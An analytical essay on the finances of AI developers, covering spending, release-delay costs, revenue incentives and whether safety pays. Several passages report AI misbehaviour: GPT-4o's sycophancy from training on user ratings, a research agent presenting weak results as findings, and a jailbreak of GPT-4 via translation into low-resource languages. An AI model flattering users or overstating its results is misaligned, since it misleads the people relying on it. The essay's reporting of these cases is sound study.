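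OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, meaning it will spend that much more than its business brings in. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), that is roughly 80% above the company's earlier forecast, which implies a forecast of about $25 billion. OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, even though it expects revenue to triple from $35 billion to about $105 billion.

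OpenAI's planned spending on computing has also grown. In February it gave investors a target of about $600 billion. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported $750 billion by 2030, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, found $856 billion in a July presentation. OpenAI could still cut any part of these plans that it has not signed for.

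Google does not publish separate accounts for its AI models. The closest figures are for Google Cloud, which sells AI but also rents out ordinary storage and computing. Its revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, made an operating profit of $40.6 billion overall.

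| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 17.0 | 10.0 | 127.6 (Google Cloud 30.7) |
| Operating profit or loss | −0.6 | −13.5 | +40.6 (Google Cloud +11.1) |
| Future spending | 895 committed | 856 planned, for computing | 1,076 committed, for all purposes |

The figures for future spending overlap, so adding them together would count some spending twice. For example, when Anthropic promises to rent computing power from Google, Google may in turn promise to buy the chips and electricity needed to supply it.

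Alphabet's business no longer brings in enough cash to pay for its construction. In the third quarter, its capital expenditure of $51.4 billion exceeded the cash from its business by $9.1 billion. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company had already raised $84.8 billion from shareholders in June. Its shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading when it announced its third-quarter results, although investors were also worried about slower growth in its search business. Even a very profitable developer has to explain to shareholders when its AI spending will pay off.

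### Revenue against capital expenditure

Amazon expects capital expenditure of $220 billion in 2026, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds these up to $720–740 billion. The four companies' January guidance implied $640 billion or more. He thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. The total leaves out some construction that the companies will pay for in other ways. For example, Meta owns only 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will pay rent to use them.

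In May, Dubach compared his narrow figure for AI revenue, $63.2 billion of documented sales, with $690 billion of capital expenditure by five companies, including Oracle. The ratio of sales to capital expenditure was 9.2%. He considers the telecoms boom of the 1990s the closest precedent and puts its peak ratio at about 28%.

The table below updates the comparison using the midpoint of the four companies' October guidance, $730 billion. It uses Menlo's annualised total as a broad revenue figure. Dubach's figure left out Anthropic, so the middle row adds four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue to it.

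| AI revenue | Amount | Share of 2026 capital expenditure ($730 billion) | Share of the AI part (about $476 billion) | Share of 2024 capital expenditure (about $250 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow: documented sales in May | $63.2 billion | 9% | 13% | 25% |
| Documented sales plus Anthropic | $131 billion | 18% | 28% | 52% |
| Broad: Menlo's total | $176.8 billion | 24% | 37% | 71% |

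The fourth column leaves out spending that the companies would have done without AI, such as replacing old servers. Dubach estimates that $400–500 billion of his $690 billion total was for AI, and the table applies the share implied by the middle of that range to the new total. His estimate is rough, but the companies' accounts support the point that some of the spending was not for AI. Only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter went to its cloud division. Some AI servers also bring in no AI revenue because their owners use them to improve search or advertising.

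The last column allows for the time it takes to build. Dubach estimates that new capacity starts earning revenue 18 to 24 months after the spending, so most of the servers that Amazon and the others buy in 2026 will not bring in revenue until 2028. It is therefore fairer to compare this year's revenue with what the companies spent in 2024. Fitzgerald reports that the third quarter's $210 billion was 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which makes that year's total about $250 billion.

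Including Anthropic's sales casts doubt on Dubach's conclusion that AI has worse coverage than telecoms did. The ratio for AI spending alone is about 28%, and the lagged ratio is much higher. But the middle row counts some money twice, such as Anthropic's payments to Amazon. Matching telecoms would also hardly be reassuring, since that boom ended in a crash.

A ratio below 100% does not mean that the spending is losing money, because the equipment lasts for years. Google puts about 65% of its technical spending into servers and network equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and 35% into data centres, which last between seven and 40. If all four companies divide their spending this way, and a data centre lasts 20 years, the annual cost of 2026's purchases is

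$730 billion × (0.65 ÷ 6 + 0.35 ÷ 20) ≈ $92 billion

The figure rises to $108 billion if servers last five years. Sales must also pay for electricity, staff and interest. Each further year of construction adds a similar or larger amount, and if the companies do spend a trillion dollars in 2027, that year's purchases alone will add $126 billion a year. Revenue has to keep growing quickly just to keep up with the cost of decisions the companies have already made.

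### Who would have to pay, and who is lending

The consulting firm BCG estimates that AI companies outside China would have to increase their revenue to $2.6 trillion a year by 2030 to pay for data centres, chips and model development and give investors a return. *Who pays for AI's $2.6 trillion build-out?* (Estrada, 2026) reports that $1.8 trillion of that would have to come from corporate budgets. These figures describe what the industry needs, not what BCG predicts companies will spend.

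It is about ten times Menlo's current total for deployment spending. In BCG's illustration, companies move $857 billion from their existing technology budgets and add $937 billion of new money, raising AI's share of those budgets from 5% today to 25%. Estrada warns that fear of falling behind competitors should not replace a business case. If the spending falls short, BCG expects price wars and losses among developers and data centre operators.

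BCG considers the AI boom more resilient than earlier booms, partly because the cloud companies have paid for much of it from their own cash flow. BCG would treat a lasting shift towards debt as a warning sign, and that shift seems to be under way. Free cash flow at the four largest spenders fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, by Fitzgerald's count, and in the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

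In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England expects large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than twice as much as last year and around 8% of all bonds from financially sound companies worldwide. The Bank warned that the scale and breadth of this financing make the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks.

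*Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) also reports the Bank's figure for the largest cloud companies' total exposure, which is just over $4 trillion. This figure covers existing debts, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment, and is not an estimate of losses. The Bank is concerned that trouble at one company could spread to others because so many of them are one another's customers, suppliers and shareholders. Alphabet's accounts contain a mild example. In the third quarter, it recorded a paper loss of $8.7 billion on its stakes in other companies, and its net income fell by 24% even though its operating profit rose.

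### What a month of delay costs

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and its safety staff ask for another month of testing. The developer's finances affect its decision in several steps.

1. The developer has signed contracts for computing that last several years, because these are cheaper than renting at short notice.
2. The payments fall due on fixed dates, whether or not the new model is on sale.
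3. During the extra month, the developer goes without the additional sales that the new model would have brought in. Some existing customers may also move to a competitor with a better model.
4. A developer that rented computing by the hour could cut its bill when sales were lower. Under fixed contracts it cannot, so almost all of the missing revenue comes out of its profit.
5. If it has no profit, it has to use its savings or ask investors for more.

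The contract payments themselves are not the cost of delay, since the developer owes them either way. What it loses is revenue. The cost of one month is

*R* × (*g* + *s* × *m*)

where *R* is monthly revenue from existing models, *g* is the share by which the new model would raise it, *s* is the share of existing sales that moves to competitors because of the delay, and *m* is the number of months before those customers return.

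A developer of about Anthropic's size, with existing sales of $6 billion a month, could lose $1.32 billion in sales by delaying a new model for one month. If the model would have added 10% to sales, the developer loses $600 million. If each month of delay also moves 1% of existing sales to competitors for a year, it loses another $720 million ($60 million a month for 12 months). On the same assumptions, a three-month delay would cost about $4 billion.

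The 10% is a guess, but a reasonable one. Anthropic's revenue grew by an average of 14% a month in the third quarter, though new models can't have been responsible for all of that. The cost of a month's delay depends even more on how many customers leave. It is $600 million if nobody does and $2.76 billion if 3% of sales move to competitors. A delay therefore costs a developer much less if its competitors are waiting too.

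Fixed contracts make little difference to this sum. At Anthropic's serving cost of about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, hourly rental would have saved the developer at most $200 million of the $1.32 billion. The contracts' larger effect is to limit how long a developer can go without growth.

The example also leaves out the stock market. If news of the delay lowered the value of a $1.4 trillion company by 1%, its shareholders would lose $14 billion, about ten times the lost sales. Anthropic's co-founders control 50.1% of the ordinary votes, so other shareholders could not force an earlier release by vote, but they could sell their shares. A lower share price would make it more expensive for the company to raise money and pay staff in stock.

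### How long a developer could afford to wait

Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, counting cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line, as Nolan reports. The three-month delay in the example would use less than 3% of that.

A harsher test is to assume that Anthropic's sales stop growing at $6 billion a month. Its operating expenses in the third quarter, excluding computing and the donation charges, were about $1.9 billion a month. With the contract payments from the schedule above, the monthly figures would be as follows.

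| $ billion per month | Until September 2027 | From October 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Contract payments | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| Other costs | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Shortfall | 1.7 | 5.6 |

On these assumptions the money would last almost three years, and the roughly $66.5 billion from new shares would add another year. In practice, lenders might withdraw the credit line long before then. Still, a developer in this position could spend several months testing a model without going bankrupt, though its managers may feel pressure from competitors or the share price to release it sooner.

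Long contracts help by spreading out the payments. Less than 8% of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the first year. A developer that delays a release could also use the time to run more safety tests on servers it has to pay for anyway. The pressure increases after September 2027, when the average monthly payment rises from $5.8 billion to $9.7 billion. By then, Anthropic will need a much larger business than it has now, and a run of slow releases in 2027 would be harder to withstand than one in 2026.

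Google is best able to wait for AI sales to cover its costs, because its operating profit in a single quarter is more than twice Anthropic's revenue. It could also slow construction, though it would still have to honour its purchase commitments.

OpenAI has less financial room than either. It has been trying to raise about $20 billion, having cut its target by $10 billion after some investors reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). The $20 billion would cover six months of the cash it expects to burn in 2027. Borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because it has no credit rating from the major agencies. Two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to go public at less than the $1.25 trillion valuation it is seeking. OpenAI's forecast also assumes that revenue will triple in a year, and a delayed model would make that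 harder to achieve while the company is asking investors to rely on the forecast.

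## Which capabilities does the money reward?

Business customers spend the most on AI that writes software. Menlo Ventures counts $77.3 billion a year in spending on AI applications, of which $34.0 billion goes to coding products and another $25.0 billion to chatbots and office assistants, together 76% of the total.

### What businesses buy

The table combines Menlo's figures for the largest categories with growth rates from 岳 and the smaller categories from SaaStr.

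| Application | Annualised spending, September 2026 | Multiple of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | $34.0 billion | 7.7 |
| Chatbots and assistants | $25.0 billion | 3 |
| Healthcare, without developers' own products | $3.7 billion | – |
| Customer success (helping buyers after a sale) | $2.7 billion | 4.3 |
| IT departments | $1.6 billion | 2.3 |
| Sales | $1.4 billion | 3.6 |
| Marketing | $1.2 billion | 1.8 |
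| Human resources | $0.9 billion | 2.5 |

Developers sell much of this software themselves. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex bring in $24 billion of the coding total, up from about $1 billion a year earlier. Independent companies sell $9.5 billion of assistants, and the developers sell the other $15.5 billion. A little over half of all application spending therefore goes to the companies that train the models, and they can see directly where their products fail.

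In some of the smaller categories, a better model may not decide the sale. ServiceNow takes 91% of AI spending in IT departments and Workday takes 68% in human resources, according to SaaStr. Both companies already held their customers' records and ran their daily processes, an advantage that is hard for a newcomer to overcome with a better model.

OpenRouter is a platform that gives software makers access to hundreds of models. Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction, produce 80% of its tokens, or 130.9 trillion a week. They overtook human users in February 2026, and their traffic has since grown 37-fold, compared with fivefold for human traffic.

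THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026) cautions that this is one platform's traffic, not all business use. At that rate, OpenRouter handles about 700 trillion tokens a month. Businesses use about 2,900 trillion a month on open-weight models alone, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Those models have 19% of business use, so the total would be roughly 15,000 trillion, more than 20 times OpenRouter's traffic. The platform also attracts software makers who like to switch between models, and they may use agents more than a bank that buys Claude through its cloud provider.

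Tokens also measure processing, not useful work. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, adds 2,000 tokens to its notes at each step, and rereads all its notes before the next one. It writes 100,000 tokens but processes about 2.5 million. An agent that keeps failing and retrying uses even more. THE Journal advises buyers to compare the cost of finishing acceptable work, including the time people spend reviewing it.

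### The premium for the strongest models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, process 19% of businesses' tokens but receive only 4% of their spending on models. The average token from a closed model must therefore cost several times as much:

(96 ÷ 81) ÷ (4 ÷ 19) ≈ 5.6

岳 reports average prices of $0.70 per million tokens for closed models and $0.13 for open-weight ones, which give almost the same ratio. A year earlier, open-weight models had 11% of use and 6% of spending, which implies a ratio of only 1.9. The ratio has nearly tripled mainly because open-weight models now cost less than a third of what they did, while closed models' average price seems to have fallen by only about a sixth.

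Companies that pay five times as much for a closed model are rewarding reliability on work where errors are expensive. Suppose a coding task takes 2 million tokens, which cost $1.40 with a closed model and $0.26 with an open-weight one. If each failure wastes $20 of a programmer's time, the closed model is worth its price as long as it fails at least 6 percentage points less often. For sorting emails by topic, where a mistake costs a few cents, the cheaper model is the better buy.

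The ratio is only a rough measure of what the best models earn. The closed average includes small, cheap models, so the premium for the best ones is probably larger. But part of the premium may be unrelated to capability. Chinese models receive 89% of US businesses' spending on open-weight models, with Moonshot's Kimi alone at 61%, and some buyers may avoid them for legal or security reasons. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers pays for chips and electricity instead of tokens, and the 4% may not include that spending.

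Use of open-weight models grew 22.5-fold in a year, compared with 12.1-fold for closed models. Besides their low price, open-weight models give companies more control, according to 观察者网, because companies can train them further for their own work and depend less on the leading developers. Only 10% of AI software makers train models further, still a small share but up from 6%, and 91% of those that do rely on an outside partner.

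Falling behind is expensive for a developer. Google's share of business spending on direct access to models dropped from 21% to 9% in a year, while Anthropic's rose from 40% to 55% and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, thinks the strongest models get most of the money but no company's lead is permanent. A developer whose model is good but not among the strongest has to compete with models that cost a fifth as much.

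### From a customer's bill to the next model

A developer that bills by usage quickly learns which work its customers value. Usage billing produced 83% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or about $3.8 billion, according to *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), an account of the prospectus by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. More than 11,900 customers spend at least $100,000 a year, including over 1,900 that spend more than $1 million and about 250 that spend more than $10 million. If each spent only the minimum for its bracket, the total would be about $5.2 billion, and the 250 largest would supply nearly half of it. Those 250 customers have a great deal of influence over what Anthropic improves next.

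This way of charging can also discourage efficiency. Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model completes a task for about 40% less than Opus 5. Customers would have to give it 67% more tasks for revenue to stay the same. A monopolist might be tempted to leave its model inefficient, but a developer with close competitors would risk losing customers by doing so.

The prospectus, as 虎嗅网 summarises it, describes two self-reinforcing loops. Growing use helps Anthropic improve Claude, and the revenue pays for further research. Anthropic's accounts support the claim about revenue, but the evidence that customers' use shapes training is more scattered and comes from several companies.

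The most direct example is the model in Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how the company trains it. When a programmer accepts a suggestion, training makes similar suggestions more likely, and when a programmer rejects one, training makes them less likely. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. Anthropic and OpenAI can't do this freely with business customers' work, because by default they don't train on it. Their product teams rely more on complaints, consenting users and their own staff's experience.

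Developers turn what they learn into training tasks. Many of these run in an *environment*, a simulated workplace where a model practises and is scored. A coding environment might be a copy of a real program with a fault, plus tests that pass once the model fixes the fault. An office-work environment might imitate a sales database. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. A month later Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to help train its models to build financial spreadsheets. Both reports show developers preparing models, or planning to prepare them, for particular kinds of well-paid work.

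Spending also influences which tasks benchmarks test. To build *GDPval* (2025), a test of office work, OpenAI picked the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output, then chose the knowledge-work occupations with the largest total wages in each. This gave 44 occupations and 1,320 tasks. An earlier OpenAI benchmark, *SWE-Lancer* (2025), used freelance programming jobs for which clients had paid a total of $1 million, so a model's score could be stated in dollars. Researchers who want a better score on such tests will work on tasks that employers and clients already pay for.

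No leading developer publishes how it divides its training budget among coding, medicine, law and other fields. There is evidence for each step linking what customers spend to how the next model is trained, but outsiders cannot check whether an extra billion dollars of coding revenue leads to more training on code.

### Is coding ahead because it pays or because a computer can check it?

Customers pay well for code, but code is also unusually easy to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. A computer can test a program in seconds for almost nothing. A company has to wait months to find out whether a marketing plan worked, and even then a rise in sales may have other causes. Menlo thinks spending is concentrated where agents have somewhere to act, a workflow to learn and results they can verify.

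A developer deciding what to train would consider both things:

return on training = *M* × *e*

Here *M* is the extra revenue from improving a capability by one step, and *e* is the number of steps that $1 billion of training buys. Suppose one step is worth $5 billion in coding and $8 billion in marketing, but $1 billion buys two steps in coding and only half a step in marketing. That $1 billion returns $10 billion in coding and $4 billion in marketing. If a step in marketing were worth 50% more, the marketing return would still be only $6 billion. If someone invented an automatic test that made marketing as easy to train as coding, the marketing return would rise to $16 billion.

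Fields where work is easy to check but brings in little money, or the reverse, help to separate the two explanations. Few companies buy mathematical proofs, yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had models that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and models have gone much further since. Ease of checking explains this better than sales do, although developers may also hope that skill in mathematics carries over to paid work. Work in marketing and human resources is harder to check, and companies spend enormous sums on both but little on AI made for them. This is weaker evidence, because when a company writes its advertisements with a general chatbot, the spending is counted under chatbots rather than marketing.

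Comparing different coding skills is informative because the same customers pay for all of them. A business wants code that works and that its programmers can maintain, but automatic tests mostly measure whether it works. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), the research organisation METR gave 18 tasks from real open-source projects to an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use as written, because of problems such as missing documentation and poor code quality. That model is long out of date, but if current models still write code that passes tests and isn't ready to use, customers' money alone has not been enough to fix the problem.

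Developers invest in what they expect to sell, so revenue can influence which capabilities they build before it arrives. On OpenRouter, agent traffic tripled in the week after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so in that case the capability came before most of the revenue. Anthropic may still have trained the model for coding because it foresaw those sales.

A better test would be a case in which either checking or demand changed and the other did not. In medicine, *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) found that companies run far more trials on patients with advanced cancer, where results come quickly, than on early treatment or prevention. In blood cancers, where regulators accept early laboratory signs that a drug works, this faster checking drew more research money to patients with a long life expectancy. A comparable test for AI would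 be whether developers buy more environments for a field after someone invents an automatic check for it, or after a government promises to pay for results.

On present evidence, where models improve fastest depends more on how easily their work can be checked than on how much customers will pay for it. Money has more influence on which of those improvements developers turn into products. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, progress on tasks that require good judgment may be slow even when customers offer a high price.

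### AI research as a commercial aim

An AI that improves AI models is valuable to a developer even if nobody else buys it, because the developer can use it in its own work. Anthropic, for example, spent about $6.5 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, excluding the cost of serving customers. If most of that went into developing models, a tool that made this work 10% more productive would have been worth about $650 million over those six months.

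*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. According to 虎嗅网, the prospectus also includes this same development, recursive self-improvement, among its safety risks.

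In a June blog post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Anthropic had already reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems, and that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The post also called for an industry-wide pause in AI development. Research progress may not have increased as much as code output, because research also depends on choosing good questions and noticing when an idea has failed.

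Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested that part of the work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

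The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. It tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak results as findings. When an AI reviewer criticised the design, the agent added caveats instead of changing the design. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, given one of the same questions, failed in nearly all the same ways.

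Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Both developers have since released stronger models, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with newer ones. The study is also not independent support for the chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe, because all three helped to write it. For now, it suggests that developers will first automate the measurable parts of their own research, such as making training faster, as they did with customers' work.

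### When attention pays

Consumers reward different things from business customers. A company that pays by usage wants finished work at a low cost. A person on a flat monthly subscription has only to stay subscribed, and heavy use costs the developer money. With advertising, longer use brings in more:

advertising revenue = users × ads seen per user × price per ad

If 500 million people each see two ads a day in a chatbot, at $10 per thousand views, the developer earns $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion a year. A third daily ad per person would add about $1.8 billion a year. The developer could get people to use the chatbot enough to see that ad by making it more useful or harder to stop using.

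OpenAI learned in April 2025 how users' approval can distort training. On 25 April, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the chatbot praising absurd business ideas and applauding a person for stopping their medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

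OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025). During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer, and OpenAI sets the weight of each signal. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI had also changed how it used memory and newer data. It believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

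A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest criticism 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while users' ratings give the criticism 0.3 and the flattery 0.9. With weight *w* on users' ratings, flattery wins when

0.6 × (1 − *w*) + 0.9 × *w* > 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.3 × *w*

which is true for any *w* above 0.25. At a weight of 20%, training still favours honesty. At 30% it favours flattery, though nobody has decided that it should.

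OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent this. The new version did well in automated tests, and trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided a release was specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the version based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch and to give testers' impressions more weight.

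The episode shows that what people approve of in the moment can be bad for them, even when a company isn't selling their attention. ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time, and a thumbs-up earns OpenAI nothing directly. Public complaints led to a fix within days, but only because the flattery was so crude. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) studied a less obvious form. It found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, so a developer watching only ratings and return visits would count that model as a success.

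Some customers will object strongly to losing such a product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI announced ads for US adults on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans, and it began testing them in February 2026. It promised that advertisers would not influence answers, that it would not sell them users' conversations, and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. These promises address the right problem, but outsiders cannot easily check the last one, because thousands of small training choices can make a model more absorbing. Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads in December 2025. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude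 free of ads, which is easier for it because it earns most of its money from businesses.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over how ChatGPT treats its users, and eight more states sued on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The attorneys general allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, while the chatbot fed delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and sometimes assisted or failed to discourage suicide or violence. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

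The complaints cover much more than the April 2025 update. In one of the private suits, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, blame the way GPT-4o encouraged him to confide in it. He died two weeks before OpenAI released the update. If courts find OpenAI liable, holding users' attention will become less profitable.

### Replacing workers, and work that nobody pays for

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) argue in *The wrong kind of AI?* that markets lead companies to put too much effort into automating existing jobs and too little into creating new tasks for people. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and could produce $40,000 of value in the next best job. A company that replaces the worker with a $48,000 machine saves $2,000, but society is $8,000 worse off because it uses $48,000 of resources to free labour worth $40,000.

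Taxes can make this worse. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the US taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%, but software and equipment at about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. A company may therefore automate a job that a person could do more cheaply before tax.

Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that people lose bargaining power when AI imitates them, because it competes with them, lowers their wages and leaves them dependent on whoever owns the machines. AI that helps people do new things makes their work more valuable. He thinks that engineers, managers and governments all have too much reason to prefer imitation. Benchmarks such as *GDPval*, which compare a model's work with that of an experienced professional, fit this preference for imitation.

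Investors can add to the pressure. Jason Lemkin of SaaStr will not invest in a company selling business agents unless customers can pay for them from budgets other than software. He looks for prices at least twice those of older competing products, and he reports that sellers had to take over work that people were doing to be paid from his own firm's staffing budget. A start-up that needs his money will find it harder to finance software that only helps an employee.

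Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply in *The Turing Transformation* that automating one person's task can make another person more capable. London's taxi drivers spend years learning the streets, but navigation software let many people without that training drive for a living. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) provide some historical support in *New Frontiers*. They found that about 60% of US workers in 2018 held jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940, but also that automation had reduced demand for labour faster in recent decades.

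Customer support shows how a market can move from AI that assists workers to AI that does their work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,200 support staff whose AI tool suggested replies. With the tool, staff resolved 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained most. The leading sellers in the customer success category are now Sierra and Decagon, whose AI agents answer customers themselves. This may still be good for customers who get help sooner, so whether the market has gone wrong here depends partly on what happens to the staff.

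Some useful capabilities have hardly any paying buyers. Few companies would pay for a chatbot that encourages lonely users to phone a friend, or for early pandemic warnings that would benefit everyone equally. Speakers of less common languages are often too few or too poor to attract investment, and neglecting their languages can hurt other people too. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu, which anyone with translation software could do, and got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time.

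Developers sometimes build such things anyway. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins and released more than 200 million predictions for free. Google could afford this because its advertising business was so profitable. A developer that has promised its next several years of revenue to computing suppliers has less money to spend on work it gives away.

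## When does it pay a company to make AI safer?

Making a model safer pays when it brings in extra sales or prevents losses that are worth more than the work costs. Suppose a developer spends $50 million making its model harder to trick into revealing confidential data. If banks then buy $80 million more of its services, and serving them costs $12 million, the developer gains $18 million. Its shareholders should want the work done even if they don't care about safety.

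People who trust markets to make AI safe expect that safety will often be profitable. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, argues that "No one says 'we want a less safe product'", in remarks summarised by Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. The economist Robin Hanson expects competition and liability to limit harm from AI much as they limit harm from companies. *Can't we limit damage from AI systems* illustrates this view with a household robot that stabs its owner instead of putting a knife in the dishwasher. The owner or the surviving family can sue and buy a different brand next time, so manufacturers gradually learn to make safer robots. Some investors are betting on the same idea. The Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund says in Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* that it aims to "make safety profitable".

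The argument that safety pays is most convincing for business customers. They can test a model before they commit to it, they buy again every month, and most have a replacement ready. eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* reports that 81% of large companies in one survey use or are testing three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. If a model deletes a company's files, the company can move its work to another developer's model within days.

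### How safety can bring in money

The simplest way for a company to profit from making AI safer is to sell reliability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune (2023) that many of its early customers were businesses that wanted a model that wouldn't behave unpredictably or make up facts. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, similarly told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that customers want to know whether the model does what they asked. A chatbot that invents a refund policy costs its buyer money, so the buyer will pay for one that doesn't, whether the seller calls the improvement safety or quality.

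A good reputation can win customers who have never had a bad experience with any model. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days after Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon in early 2026, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). But the app is free to download, and almost any publicity can cause a burst of downloads.

Large buyers can also make safety a condition of sale. A bank's security team might reject any supplier that can't show how it protects customer records, however good its model is. Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Developers have a strong reason to meet such requirements but little reason to exceed them.

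Some safety research also improves the product. The best example is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published an early version in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later applied it to its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The trained models also made up facts less often. OpenAI then used a similar method for ChatGPT, and other developers adopted it because customers wanted models that followed instructions.

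The same kind of training rewards whatever people approve of, which later helped produce the flattering version of GPT-4o. Other safety research took much longer to become useful to customers. Anthropic has long studied interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. Dario Amodei said in 2024 that this work had no commercial application for three or four years (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). A developer that funded only what customers would pay for would probably have closed its interpretability team.

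### The race to the top

Dario Amodei hopes that competition will spread safety work even when customers don't ask for it. He calls this a "race to the top", which Anthropic (2026) defines as a situation where companies have an incentive to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them.

In his account, much of the pressure on companies to make AI safer comes from recruitment and fear of embarrassment. When researchers join Anthropic because of its interpretability team, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then start their own teams, since "No one wants to look like the irresponsible actor." Anthropic loses its advantage and has to find something else the others aren't doing yet.

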